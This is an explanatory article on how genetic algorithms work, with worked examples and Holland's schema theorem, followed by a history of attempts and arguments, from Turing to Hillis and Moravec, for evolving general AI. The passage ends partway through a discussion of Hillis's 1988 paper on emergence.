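# Genetic algorithms as a route to general AI: the hopes of the 1990s and the dispute over the biological analogy

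## How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones, and varies the copies by mutation and recombination. It is the best-known method in evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that bases its search methods on Darwin's theory of evolution. Most people use genetic algorithms to find better solutions to practical problems such as circuit layout or factory scheduling. In the 1990s, some computer scientists and writers also hoped they would lead to general AI, a system with intellectual abilities about as broad as a human's. One round of the procedure is short enough to carry out with pencil and paper.

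### The loop

The experimenter first chooses an encoding, a way of writing any possible answer as a string of symbols. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that has to travel from an entrance to an exit in no more than 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so 200 bits describe a complete route.

The experimenter also writes a fitness function, a rule that scores each candidate and determines which ones the program copies. For the robot, the program simulates a route and counts how many steps the robot is from the exit when the route ends. Fewer steps mean higher fitness. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible routes, about 10⁶⁰, so no computer could try them all.

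The simplest form of the algorithm then runs like this:

1. Fill the population with random strings.
2. Score every string with the fitness function.
3. Draw two parents at random, giving better odds to strings with higher scores. The same string can become a parent more than once.
4. With some fixed probability, cut both parents at the same random point and swap everything after the cut. This is crossover: making a new candidate by joining parts of two parents. Otherwise the two offspring are plain copies.
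5. Go through the offspring bit by bit and flip each bit with a small probability, for example 0.001. This is mutation.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the offspring are as numerous as the old population. Put them in its place and return to step 2.

Each pass through the loop is called a generation, and Mitchell says a typical run lasts 50 to 500 or more generations. Almost every step involves chance, so two runs on the same problem will differ in their details, and researchers often report averages over many runs. The program stops when it finds a string that is good enough. Since that may never happen, the experimenter usually also sets a limit on computing time or stops the run once the scores no longer improve.

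### One generation by hand

Suppose the task is to find the 8-bit string with the most ones. The answer is obvious, which makes the algorithm easy to follow. Fitness is the number of ones in a string, and the starting population has four strings.

| String | Fitness | Chance of selection in each draw | Expected places among four parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11010010 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 00101111 | 5 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
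| 11100111 | 6 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| 00010001 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The four scores add up to 17, so the third string has a 6 in 17 chance of selection each time the program draws a parent. The weakest string has roughly a two in five chance of becoming a parent at least once in four draws. Weak strings are deliberately given a chance. Eiben and Smith (2012) explain in *Evolutionary Algorithms* that a search which breeds only from the best can become too greedy and end up in a local optimum, a solution better than everything close to it but worse than the best one elsewhere.

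If the first draw picks the third string and the second, and the program cuts both after bit four, the pieces are 1110|0111 and 0010|1111. The program then swaps the tails. One child is 11101111, which combines the good beginning of the third string with the good ending of the second. Its fitness is 7, higher than either parent's. The other child, 00100111, scores 4. The swap leaves the total number of 1s at eleven but gathers more of them into one string, which selection will favour in the next round. John Holland, who devised the genetic algorithm, built a theory on this joining of good parts.

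The result also depended on where the cut fell. Cutting after bit two or three would have produced the same children as the actual cut. Cutting after bit one would have produced children that scored 6 and 5, and cutting after bit five, six or seven would have produced copies of the parents.

For the second pair, the program happens to draw the third string again, this time with the first, and cuts both after bit six. The children are 11100110 and 11010011, each with a fitness of 5. The string 00010001 has no descendants.

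The last step is mutation. The best child, 11101111, has a zero in the fourth position, as did both its parents, so crossing them could not have produced a one there. Flipping that bit gives 11111111 and completes the task. Average fitness has risen from 4.25 to 5.5 in one generation.

At a mutation rate of 0.001, the program would make that flip only about once in a thousand tries, so a real run would probably reach eight ones another way. For instance, crossing 11101111 with 11010011 after bit three gives 11110011, and crossing that with another copy of 11101111 after bit four gives 11111111. The intermediate string scores only 6, less than the 7 of its better parent, so this route works only if selection keeps that string despite its lower score.

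Nearly every step in the loop comes in several versions. The textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes tournament selection, in which the program picks a small group at random and takes the fittest member as a parent, and truncation selection, in which only the top fraction of the population breeds. Truncation tends to be fast but can leave the population with little variety. Crossover can use two cuts, or choose each bit separately from one parent or the other. The program may also replace only part of the population at a time. According to Eiben and Smith, a well-designed evolutionary algorithm can perform orders of magnitude better than a poorly designed one, yet practitioners mostly choose these settings by convention, habit and small trials.

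### Where biology comes in, and where the experimenter does

The terms come from biology. The string corresponds to a genome (many authors write "chromosome") and each position in it to a gene. Breeding from the higher-scoring strings corresponds to natural selection. Crossover corresponds roughly to sex, or more exactly to recombination between two organisms with a single chromosome each, and the random flips correspond to mutation. Mitchell says that the biological versions are much more complicated, and critics later emphasized what the algorithm leaves out.

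In a genetic algorithm, a person writes the fitness function and so decides in advance what will count as success. Nobody wrote one for nature, where an animal's success in leaving offspring depends on the weather, its food, its rivals and much else, all of which change as it and other species evolve. Eiben and Smith (2015), in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, write that the computer let experimenters design and run evolutionary processes "from above". Breeders of plants and animals could previously influence only survival and mating.

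Mitchell recounts an experiment by the political scientist Robert Axelrod that shows how much this choice matters. Axelrod evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players always gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The players met repeatedly, so a strategy could respond to earlier moves. Each strategy was a string of 70 symbols, and the population had 20 members.

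In the first version, fitness was a strategy's average score against eight fixed opponents written by people. Most of the evolved strategies resembled Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then repeats the other player's last move. Many runs also found strategies that scored well above Tit for Tat by exploiting particular weaknesses in the eight opponents, but there was no reason to expect them to do as well against others. In the second version, Axelrod kept the same encoding but scored the strategies by their games against one another. Uncooperative strategies took over at first, but after 10 to 20 generations the trend reversed, and strategies that returned cooperation and punished betrayal spread.

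Some simulations have no explicit score. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe a simulated world in which creatures look for food, avoid predators and reproduce once they have stored enough energy. Fitness in this world is whatever helps a creature survive and reproduce. This is closer to natural selection, although the experimenter still decides how much energy food provides and what the predators can do.

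### Genotype and phenotype

Biologists distinguish an organism's genes from its body and behaviour, and the algorithm makes a similar distinction. The genotype is the encoded description that the program copies and varies, and the phenotype is what that description produces. In the robot example, the genotype is a string of 200 bits and the phenotype is a route across the floor. Crossover and mutation change the genotype, while selection depends on how well the phenotype performs.

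Eiben and Smith give an example in which the candidates are whole numbers. The number 18 is a phenotype, and its binary form, 10010, is the genotype. If the task is to maximise the number's square, the fitness of 10010 is 18², or 324. Flipping the last bit gives 19, but flipping the first gives 2. So the smallest change to the genotype may change the phenotype slightly or greatly, depending on the encoding. This matters because the search can make progress only if similar candidates tend to have similar fitness.

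In the task of counting ones, the genotype and the phenotype are the same string. Many practical uses are similar. Toffoli (2000) points out in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* that the genotype is typically a direct listing of the phenotype, such as the cities on a salesman's tour in order, the starting times of jobs in a workshop, or the numerical parameters of an aircraft design. But an animal's genome contains no such list of the animal's parts, and the body has to develop.

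This division is useful in practice because only the decoding of the genotype and the fitness function depend on the problem, and the rest of the loop can stay the same. Toffoli compares the algorithm to a standard amplifier circuit into which the engineer inserts one custom-made component. Nothing in the loop restricts what a string may describe, so a string could in principle describe a program that thinks. However, Eiben and Smith warn that an algorithm formally suited to a problem is not guaranteed to search for solutions effectively or efficiently.

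### The family of evolutionary methods

Evolutionary computation has four historical branches, which share the loop and differ mainly in what they evolve and how they vary it.

- Genetic algorithms evolve strings over a small alphabet, usually ones and zeros, and rely chiefly on crossover, with mutation in the background.
- Evolution strategies evolve lists of real numbers, mainly by adding small random amounts to them and keeping the best results.
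- Evolutionary programming originally evolved finite-state machines, simple devices that step between a fixed set of states as they read their input, and it uses mutation without crossover.
- Genetic programming evolves computer programs, usually written as trees, and makes new ones mostly by swapping branches between two parents.

Eiben and Smith regard these divisions as largely a product of history, and many algorithms fit none of them neatly.

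A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Evolutionary search can also be used to find a network's weights or structure, a method called neuroevolution. In a basic version that Risi and colleagues describe, the algorithm tries 100 random sets of weights on a task and keeps the best 20. It then makes 80 new sets from those by crossover and mutation, and tests the whole population again.

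### Two rival methods

The simplest competitor is hill climbing, which changes one candidate at a time and keeps a change if the score does not fall. The name comes from picturing the candidates as places on a map, with fitness as the height of the ground. Hill climbing does very well on the eight-bit task because every flip from zero to one raises the score. A climber that starts at 00010001 needs six such flips and has no lower peak to get stuck on. On rougher ground, it may stop at the top of a minor hill because every small step from there leads down.

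A population is supposed to help with that. Risi and colleagues argue that its members can explore several peaks at once, and that crossover allows long jumps between them. They concede that in practice most surviving candidates in a simple genetic algorithm tend to gather around one local optimum over time. Progress is typically quick at the start of a run and then levels off. A population also takes more computation, since the computer has to score every member in every generation, so its advantage over a lone climber has to be shown by experiments on particular problems.

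The other rival is gradient descent, which computes how the error changes with every parameter and moves all of them to reduce it. It is the usual way to train neural networks. It can be called a kind of hill climbing, since it also improves a single candidate step by step, but it uses much more information. A genetic algorithm gets only a score for each network it tests, while gradient descent computes which way to move each weight and how strongly the error will respond.

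Gradient-based training requires an error that varies smoothly with a neural network's weights. A string of ones and zeros does not vary smoothly, so it provides no slope to follow. When a reward arrives only after a long series of actions, it is also hard to work out which action led to it. A genetic algorithm can still run in both cases because it requires only a score for each candidate solution.

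Mitchell attributes much of the complexity of the living world, including human intelligence, to the simple rules of evolution. People who hoped genetic algorithms would lead to general AI went further and reasoned that if evolution produced human minds, the evolution of programs should produce artificial ones.

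## Evolution as a method for AI before the boom, 1950 to 1989

The idea of creating machine intelligence through something like evolution is older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1955. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) raised it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test. To pass the test, a machine has to hold a written conversation well enough that a questioner cannot tell it from a person. Turing thought this would take no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day, might fill that in fifty years if they wasted nothing, and Turing wanted a faster method.

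Turing suggested writing a program like the mind of a child and then educating it. Nobody could expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

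Turing hoped that the process would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages. He also argued that the experimenter need not wait for a lucky mutation, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. This requires an understanding of the machine that later enthusiasts for genetic algorithms hoped to do without. Turing's procedure was closer to design by trial and error than to a genetic algorithm, because it had no population or crossover and the experimenter chose the changes.

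Turing also noted that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can receive no more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted a second channel of communication, such as instructions in a symbolic language. A fitness function has the same limit because it returns only a score.

### Friedberg's learning programs and Minsky's diagnosis

In the summer of 1957, at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, a Harvard medical student named Richard Friedberg tried to make a computer improve its own programs. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958) quotes him as arguing that to make a machine translate languages or practise a profession, people would have to either reduce those activities to an exact science or build a machine that could do things "without being told precisely how".

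Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer called Herman, along with a "Teacher" that checked Herman's answers and a "Learner" that altered its program. Each program had 64 instructions. A typical task was to read two bits from storage and write down a 1 only if both were 1. The Learner tried many programs and kept a record for each of the 64 locations. Friedberg wrote in 1958 that it favoured the instruction in each location that had most often been part of a successful program.

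Friedberg's machine solved some very simple problems, but its first success came only after several hundred thousand failures. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in his survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), that the machine took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Friedberg was not satisfied either. He told the Crimson that the work was as close to its ultimate goals as the first person to notice paper sticking to a comb was to discovering radio.

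A second round of experiments changed how the Learner worked and started it with some useful instructions. In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) compared the Learner with machines that did not score individual instructions and concluded that the scoring could help. Minsky disagreed. The improved machine still did slightly worse than chance, and he thought each improvement had worked only by making the search more random.

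Minsky gave two reasons for the failure, the first of which was the shape of the search space. He thought that on hard problems, the greater trouble for hill climbing was finding any significant peak at all, rather than getting stuck on a false one, as many people supposed. A small change to a program usually makes either no difference to its performance or a very large one, so a program one instruction away from the right answer may score no better than a random one. The landscape is then mostly flat, like a series of mesas, and a search that takes small steps gets no information about which way to go.

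The other reason was what Minsky called the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess may involve a million internal decisions and end in a single win or loss, so the result gives little information about which decisions were good. In a working program, groups of instructions succeed together, so rewarding each instruction separately is not much use.

Friedberg and colleagues did succeed with one change, which used no reward mechanism. They split a problem into parts and had the machine solve them in order of difficulty. If a random program solves each of two small, unrelated tasks once in 200,000 tries, a search that gets credit only for solving both at once will need about 40 billion tries, but a search that can solve them one after the other will need about 400,000.

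Minsky concluded that a learning machine needs a graded sequence of problems, each new one solvable by combining methods the machine already has. Otherwise, its designers would have to build in advanced abilities at the start or rely on the "fantastic exploratory processes found perhaps only in the history of organic evolution". Minsky suspected that even in evolution, genetic systems must have developed special mechanisms early on, such as crossing over between chromosomes, that kept together the groups of genes relevant to a subproblem.

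Friedberg's machine did not breed a population of programs, so its failure did not test genetic algorithms. But the mesa problem affects any method that searches for programs by making small changes and scoring the results.

### Machines that predict the next symbol

Lawrence Fogel, an engineer at General Dynamics in San Diego, chose to work with something easier to vary than a computer program. According to the engineering history site ETHW's *Lawrence J. Fogel*, he began work on evolutionary programming in 1960 and wrote a doctoral dissertation on it in 1964. The dissertation became the basis for a 1966 book with Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*. The book made its claim about AI explicit, defining intelligent behaviour as the ability to predict one's environment and to turn each prediction into a suitable response for a given objective.

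The environment was a string of symbols, and the candidates were finite-state machines, each written as a table of which symbol to output and which state to enter next. A one-state machine that always outputs the opposite of the symbol it has just read will predict the string 101010… perfectly. Longer patterns generally require more states. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel's *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines* lists five kinds of mutation: adding a state, deleting a state, changing the starting state, changing an output symbol and changing a transition.

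*Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1965) described a version in which one machine produced one mutated offspring, and whichever of the two predicted the history better became the next parent. This is essentially hill climbing. The experiments in the book *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* kept three machines. According to lecture slides about the book, which have the same title, each machine produced one offspring and the best three of the six survived. After every five rounds, the best machine predicted the next symbol, and the history grew by one symbol.

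One experiment, run on endless repetitions of 101110011101, produced a series of perfect predictors after only 19 symbols. The machines tended to grow, since a large enough machine can store the whole sequence it has seen. A penalty of 0.01 per state kept them smaller with little loss of accuracy. When the experimenters swapped the 0s and 1s partway through a run, the machines quickly added states as they unlearned the old pattern.

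A harder test used a string with a 1 in each position whose number is prime: 01101010001 and so on. The machines scored well and ended up with very few states, but primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so a machine can score well by nearly always predicting 0. The experimenters then gave more credit for predicting a rare symbol, and the machines began to treat multiples of 2 and 3 as not prime and showed signs of doing the same for 5. A finite-state machine can do this by counting in a cycle. It could never predict all the primes, because if its predictions were always correct they would eventually repeat, and the primes never settle into a repeating pattern.

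The book also compared the evolving machines with people, who saw ten symbols at a time and guessed the next. The machines consistently did better. They did less well at classification. The experimenters generated 16 signals in four families and evolved a predictor for each signal. Every machine predicted its own signal well, but its scores on the others did not sort the signals into the families that a person would see at a glance.

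Reviewers were hostile to the book. It was easy to criticize because its experiments fell far short of its title. They used small machines to continue short patterns, which showed little about language, planning or reasoning.

Twenty years later the programme was still working on the same 12-symbol pattern. *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming* (Fogel and Fogel, 1986), a report for the US Army, called for a new beginning in the study of prediction, control and other aspects of intelligence. Fogel and Fogel ran ten experiments in which each symbol had a one-in-six chance of changing, so even a perfect model of the pattern could be right only 83% of the time. The best run reached about 65%, and the worst showed no sign of doing better than 50% after 196 predictions. With no noise, raising the chance of adding a state to 30% and lowering the chance of deleting one to 10%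 produced five perfect predictors in ten runs, whereas thirty earlier runs had produced none.

### Holland's schema theorem

John Holland, at the University of Michigan, wanted a general theory of adaptation that would apply to both living things and machines, and published it in 1975 as *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. David Fogel's *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (1994) names Fraser, Bremermann and Reed among others who proposed similar algorithms for simulating genetics. Holland's distinctive contribution was a mathematical account of how selection and crossover affect the patterns inside the strings.

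A schema is a pattern with some positions fixed and the others free. If # stands for "either symbol", the schema 1#### covers all 16 five-bit strings that begin with 1. Holland's schema theorem gives a lower limit on how many strings matching a schema to expect in the next generation. For the simple genetic algorithm, with selection in proportion to fitness, crossover at a single cut and bit-by-bit mutation, it can take this form:

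E[m′] ≥ m × (f / F) × (1 − c × d / (L − 1)) × (1 − u)ᵏ

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of strings in the present population that match the schema, and E[m′] is the expected number in the next generation.
- f is the average fitness of those m strings, and F is the average fitness of the whole population.
- c is the probability that a pair of parents undergoes crossover.
- d is the distance between the first and last fixed positions of the schema.
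- L is the length of the strings, so there are L − 1 places to cut.
- u is the probability that mutation flips any given bit.
- k is the number of fixed positions in the schema.

Selection alone gives the matching strings an average of m × f / F places among the parents. A crossover cut can break up the schema only if it falls between the outermost fixed positions, which has a probability of d / (L − 1). The schema then survives mutation only if none of its k fixed bits changes. The result is a lower limit because the formula leaves out cases in which crossover or mutation creates the schema afresh.

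David Fogel's article contains a population of four strings that can be used for an example calculation. Each string is a binary number whose fitness is its square.

| String | Number | Fitness |
|---|---:|---:|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 |

The average fitness F is 292.5. Let the crossover probability be 0.8 and the mutation probability 0.001. The theorem then gives the following limits for three schemata:

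| Schema | m | f | d | k | Lower limit on the expected number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1#### | 2 | 468.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.20 |
| 11### | 1 | 576 | 1 | 2 | 1.57 |
| 1###0 | 1 | 576 | 4 | 2 | 0.39 |

Strings that begin with 1 should increase from two of the four to about 3.2. The other two schemata have the same fitness and the same number of fixed bits, but their limits differ by a factor of four because any cut separates the fixed bits of 1###0, whereas only one cut in four can separate those of 11###. Short patterns with above-average fitness therefore have the best guarantee of spreading.

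The limit can be far below the true expectation. If the first part of one parent begins with 1 and the last part of the other ends in 0, crossover will produce a string that matches 1###0, even when neither parent matched it. Counting all possible pairs gives an expected number of about 1.8 matching strings, more than four times the limit.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns an average over a single generation. In this population, even the best string, 11000, has about a 1 in 15 chance of not becoming a parent. Fogel notes that selection in proportion to fitness cannot guarantee that the search will settle on the best solution, since it may lose its best string at any time. Many programs avoid this by always copying the best string unchanged into the next generation.

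The growth rate also cannot be assumed to stay the same in every generation. If strings beginning with 1 kept multiplying by 1.6, a population of four would contain more than five of them after two generations. Their advantage shrinks as they spread, because the population's average fitness rises towards their own.

### Implicit parallelism and the building-block hypothesis

Every five-bit string matches 32 schemata, or patterns, because each position can be either fixed or free. Scoring one string therefore gives a little information about all 32. Holland called this implicit parallelism and estimated that a population of n strings usefully processes on the order of n³ schemata per generation.

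This was also an argument for writing everything in ones and zeros. Distinguishing 1,024 possible answers takes ten binary digits, and each string then matches 1,024 schemata. An alphabet of four symbols needs only five positions, but each string matches only 32 schemata. Holland proved that a two-symbol alphabet gives the largest number of schemata. Fogel reports that not all later researchers accepted the advice to use binary. Zbigniew Michalewicz found that ordinary decimal-style numbers gave faster and more precise results than bit strings on numerical problems.

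A population can also provide very little information about each schema. In the population above, 11000 matches 32 schemata and is the only string that matches 14 of them. All 14 receive the same estimate, 576, so a single generation cannot show which bits made the string good and which just happened to be there. Even 1####, which is better sampled, has an estimated fitness of 468.5, while the average over all 16 strings it covers is 573.5.

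The larger claim, the building-block hypothesis, is that a genetic algorithm finds good solutions by combining building blocks, which are short patterns in the encoding that raise fitness. Crossover is supposed to join them into longer, fitter patterns. This would answer Minsky's objection, because the search would solve parts of a problem and keep those solutions.

The schema theorem does not prove that joining good patterns produces better solutions. It gives a limit for the spread of each pattern separately, and two good patterns may be bad together. Suppose that 00 scores 0, 01 scores 4, 10 scores 7 and 11 scores 5. Strings with a 1 in first place average 6, against 2 for the others. Strings with a 1 in second place average 4.5, against 3.5. Each pattern looks like a building block, but joining them gives 11, which scores lower than 10. Researchers later called problems with such misleading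 patterns deceptive. Experiments are needed to find out how often real problems resemble them, and researchers in the 1990s ran tests on problems they had designed to suit crossover.

Holland's attempt at a thinking machine was the classifier system, a collection of if-then rules that a genetic algorithm improves. The "if" part of each rule is a string of 0, 1 and #, so it is a schema and can apply to many situations. Messages from the surroundings activate matching rules, which send messages that activate other rules or cause an action. Holland and the psychologist Judith Reitman published the first working system in 1978 and tested it on simple mazes.

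Later versions handled credit assignment with a method Holland called the bucket brigade. Rules compete by bidding, and a winning rule passes the amount of its bid to the rules whose messages activated it. A reward at the end of a sequence gradually reaches the earlier rules that made it possible. The genetic algorithm then breeds new rules from the ones with the most credit. This was a much more direct approach to cognition than tuning a list of numbers, but long chains of rules proved hard to maintain.

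### Goldberg's textbook

David Goldberg, a civil engineer who had studied with Holland, wrote a dissertation on using genetic algorithms and learned rules to control gas pipelines. In 1989 he published *Genetic Algorithms in Search, Optimization, and Machine Learning*, a textbook with worked examples, exercises and Pascal code. A reader could copy the code, write a fitness function and try the method on a problem at work. The book also covered classifier systems, but its main effect was to establish the genetic algorithm as an engineer's tool for finding good designs and schedules.

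Before the boom, few people in AI paid much attention to simulated evolution. In the 1970s and 1980s, the field worked mostly on logic, symbolic reasoning and expert systems, which are programs built from rules that specialists supply. Holland's 1975 book sold only about 2,500 copies before its reissue in 1992. The groups that simulated evolution worked largely apart from one another, and according to Fogel, the name "evolutionary computation" dates only from 1991.

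## The argument for evolving a mind, and why it spread, 1987 to 1999

In September 1987 the computer scientist Christopher Langton held the first workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media. Over the next dozen years, the proposal to evolve an artificial mind moved from specialist reports into popular books and magazines. Its best-known advocate was Daniel Hillis, an American computer scientist who had first tried to build a thinking machine by ordinary engineering.

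### Three hundred years of engineering

Hillis gave the fullest version of the argument in *Close to the Singularity*, a chapter of the 1995 book *The Third Culture*. He had designed the Connection Machine, a computer in which tens of thousands of simple processors work at the same time, and founded Thinking Machines Corporation in 1983 to build it. When he started out, he believed that people could engineer each piece of intelligence. He still thought so in principle, but he now expected it to take three hundred years, and he wanted to finish in his lifetime.

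He starts from how engineers handle complexity. They divide a machine into parts, agree on how the parts will connect, and give each part to a team. For a mind, one team might take vision and another grammar. The vision team would split its job into depth perception, colour recognition and so on, and the depth team would split its job again, until tens of thousands of people were working on modules. Hillis doubted that the brain was divided so neatly. Biological systems have a rough hierarchy, but their parts also interact in ways that do not follow it. He had met a similar difficulty at work, where a Connection Machine had a few hundred billion active parts and even its designers did not really understand how they interacted.

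The alternative was to copy evolution, which had already produced human beings and "wasn't engineering". Computers had become fast enough to simulate it, so Hillis thought people might be able to set up conditions in which intelligent programs would evolve. The experimenter would define the goal and leave the method to selection. Hillis had already evolved programs that sorted numbers well, though he could not say how they worked.

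Speed was an important part of the case. Each generation took a few milliseconds, and Hillis said this let him run the equivalent of millions of years of evolution in a few minutes. At five milliseconds per generation, ten minutes is enough for 120,000 generations, which would take humans three million years at 25 years each. But this comparison counts only generations. An animal grows, learns and tries to survive for years among other animals, all of which affects whether it leaves offspring, while a sorting program only runs for an instant on a list of numbers.

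Hillis also considered whether anyone should trust a program that nobody understands with a task such as flying an airliner. He answered that passengers already trust a human pilot, whose brain came from a very similar process, and that he had less confidence in the aircraft, which very smart engineers had designed precisely. But his comparison omits that airlines have long experience of how people behave and that a pilot can answer questions about a decision, while an evolved program comes only with the tests it has passed.

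### Other advocates

Hugo de Garis, who worked at a research laboratory in Kyoto, saw the opacity of evolved systems as a reason to build them. Selection needs only a measure of performance, so he thought evolution could produce machines too complex for anyone to design or understand.

David Fogel, the son of Lawrence Fogel, called his 1995 book *Evolutionary Computation: Toward a New Philosophy of Machine Intelligence*. He thought AI researchers had spent too much effort copying the behaviour of human experts and too little on the process that makes a system intelligent. His 1994 survey, reprinted in *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation*, gives a reason to expect evolution to be good at this. Species have solved problems that involve chaos, chance, change over time and nonlinear interactions between parts, and classic optimisation methods do badly on such problems. In a 2000 article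 in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Fogel suggested that the field might "fulfill the dream of artificial intelligence", by which he meant a computer that could teach itself to be an expert in any chosen subject.

Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired* magazine, brought these ideas to general readers in *Out of Control* (1994). Hillis told Kelly that people know only two ways of making extremely complicated things, engineering and evolution, and that evolution will make the more complex ones. Kelly was enthusiastic but worried about time, because natural evolution had taken ages even with an enormous number of trials running at once all over the planet. He raised this with Thomas Ray, a biologist who had created Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs. Ray shared the worry but was amazed at how quickly his programs had evolved on a single simulated processor. Their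 generations lasted a fraction of a second, and he could raise the mutation rate whenever he liked. He was not sure, but he thought a computer might produce more evolution than nature.

### The argument in steps

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments based on the fact that blind evolution produced intelligence. The first, the argument from problem difficulty, is that creating intelligence therefore cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably manage it before long by some method. The second, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is that computers will soon be able to repeat evolution's search, so running genetic algorithms will produce comparable results, including systems with human-level intelligence.

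Neither argument shows that evolving a mind is the natural or obvious way to get one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if human intelligence evolved, then genetic algorithms are one way of producing intelligence, but they need not be the only way or the easiest. The stronger claim, which Hillis came close to making, needs all of the following:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. It did not need extraordinary luck to do so.
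3. Computers are fast enough, or soon will be, to repeat as much of the search as was necessary.
4. A genetic algorithm shares the features of natural evolution that did the work.
5. Other methods will fail or take much longer.
6. Therefore, people who want to build a mind should evolve one.

Almost nobody in the debate disputed that human intelligence evolved, but it is hard to check how much luck that took. Suppose that evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. The intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if success were common. People therefore cannot infer from their own existence whether such success is common or rare. Shulman and Bostrom say that earlier versions of the argument ignored this problem. They think other evidence, such as abilities that evolved separately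 in different lineages, rules out many, though not all, of the ways in which intelligence could be exceedingly hard to evolve.

The fourth step is the biological analogy. Shulman and Bostrom do not list it separately, because they suppose that a fast enough computer running genetic algorithms can match the total "optimization power" of natural selection. This treats that power as a quantity that a simple program could supply as well as nature did. Critics in the 1990s and later mostly attacked this step.

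### Moravec's argument was about engineering

Writers often mention Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later Carnegie Mellon, alongside Hillis, but he drew a different conclusion. His *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) begins with the natural history of intelligence. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and camera-like eyes independently of vertebrates. Some birds rival the highest mammals at certain kinds of learning, using brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec reasons that if intelligence has appeared more than once, it is probably easier to construct than people assume.

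This evidence has limits. All these animals descend from an early creature that already had a simple network of nerves, so they cannot show how hard it was for such a creature to evolve. As Moravec acknowledged, neither octopuses nor crows have developed a technological culture.

Moravec then argued that evolution and engineering face the same obstacle. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of components, so searching for the best arrangement of a large machine soon becomes hopeless. Both get around this by making small assemblies first and then combining them, as when cells evolved before organs and organs before animals. Designers should therefore eventually be able to build anything that evolution has built.

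Moravec's favourite comparison was with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and within a few decades of the first aeroplanes engineers had far surpassed them without using an evolutionary process. Engineers had previously lacked engine power, and Moravec thought AI lacked computing power. He estimated that the human visual system carries out about 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a complete image of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, took 160 seconds to perform one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this figure to roughly 100,000, reasoning that a program need not apply every operation to every part of the image.

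Moravec expected the gap to close in about ten years. Two decades later, in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), he still held that progress toward intelligent machines depends on computing power, and estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. Throughout, he treated evolution as proof that intelligent machines were possible, but expected engineers with faster computers to build them.

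Faster computers might not be enough to reach human-level intelligence. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file from the Stanford laboratory's archive, responds to an earlier draft of Moravec's essay. It says that existing ideas in AI might fall short even with a billion times the processing power, and that the computers of 1976 might be adequate if programmed well enough. This objection also applies to simulated evolution, since a faster computer speeds up a badly designed simulation without improving it.

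### Did other methods have to fail?

Hillis's figure of three hundred years is the main support for thinking that engineers could not succeed first, and he gave no calculation for it. His description of engineering as a hierarchy of boxes fits much AI research up to that time, but designing every part and evolving the whole were not the only options. By the late 1980s many researchers were training neural networks by gradient descent. Nobody designs the weights of such a network, and often nobody can explain them, so this method also produces working systems that people do not fully understand.

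Other people who expected thinking machines did not treat evolution as the obvious route. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, opens *Technological Singularity* with four ways technology might create greater-than-human intelligence: computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, closer links between computers and people, and biological improvements to the human mind. He expected such intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030. His list does not include evolving the software, though he expected writing it to involve many false starts and much experimentation.

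### Hillis's doubts in 1988

Hillis had set out some of the weaknesses himself in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988). The paper discusses emergent behaviour, in which many simple parts following simple rules produce something more organised than any of them. Snowflakes and whirlpools, for example, come from the rules that govern water molecules. If intelligence emerged from neurons in the same way, an engineer might connect enough artificial neurons and wait for the network to start thinking.

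He called the idea seductive because it would let people build intelligence without first understanding it. But the concept of emergence did not explain how to build such a system or why it would work.

Hillis used the simulation of fluids to illustrate how a little understanding could still help a great deal. Programmers had reproduced whirlpools and turbulence with imaginary particles that all had the same mass and speed, moved along a hexagonal grid and bounced off each other like billiard balls. Real molecules behave quite differently, but the simulation worked because physicists knew a lot about fluids and could tell which features mattered, such as the conservation of energy, and which they could leave out.

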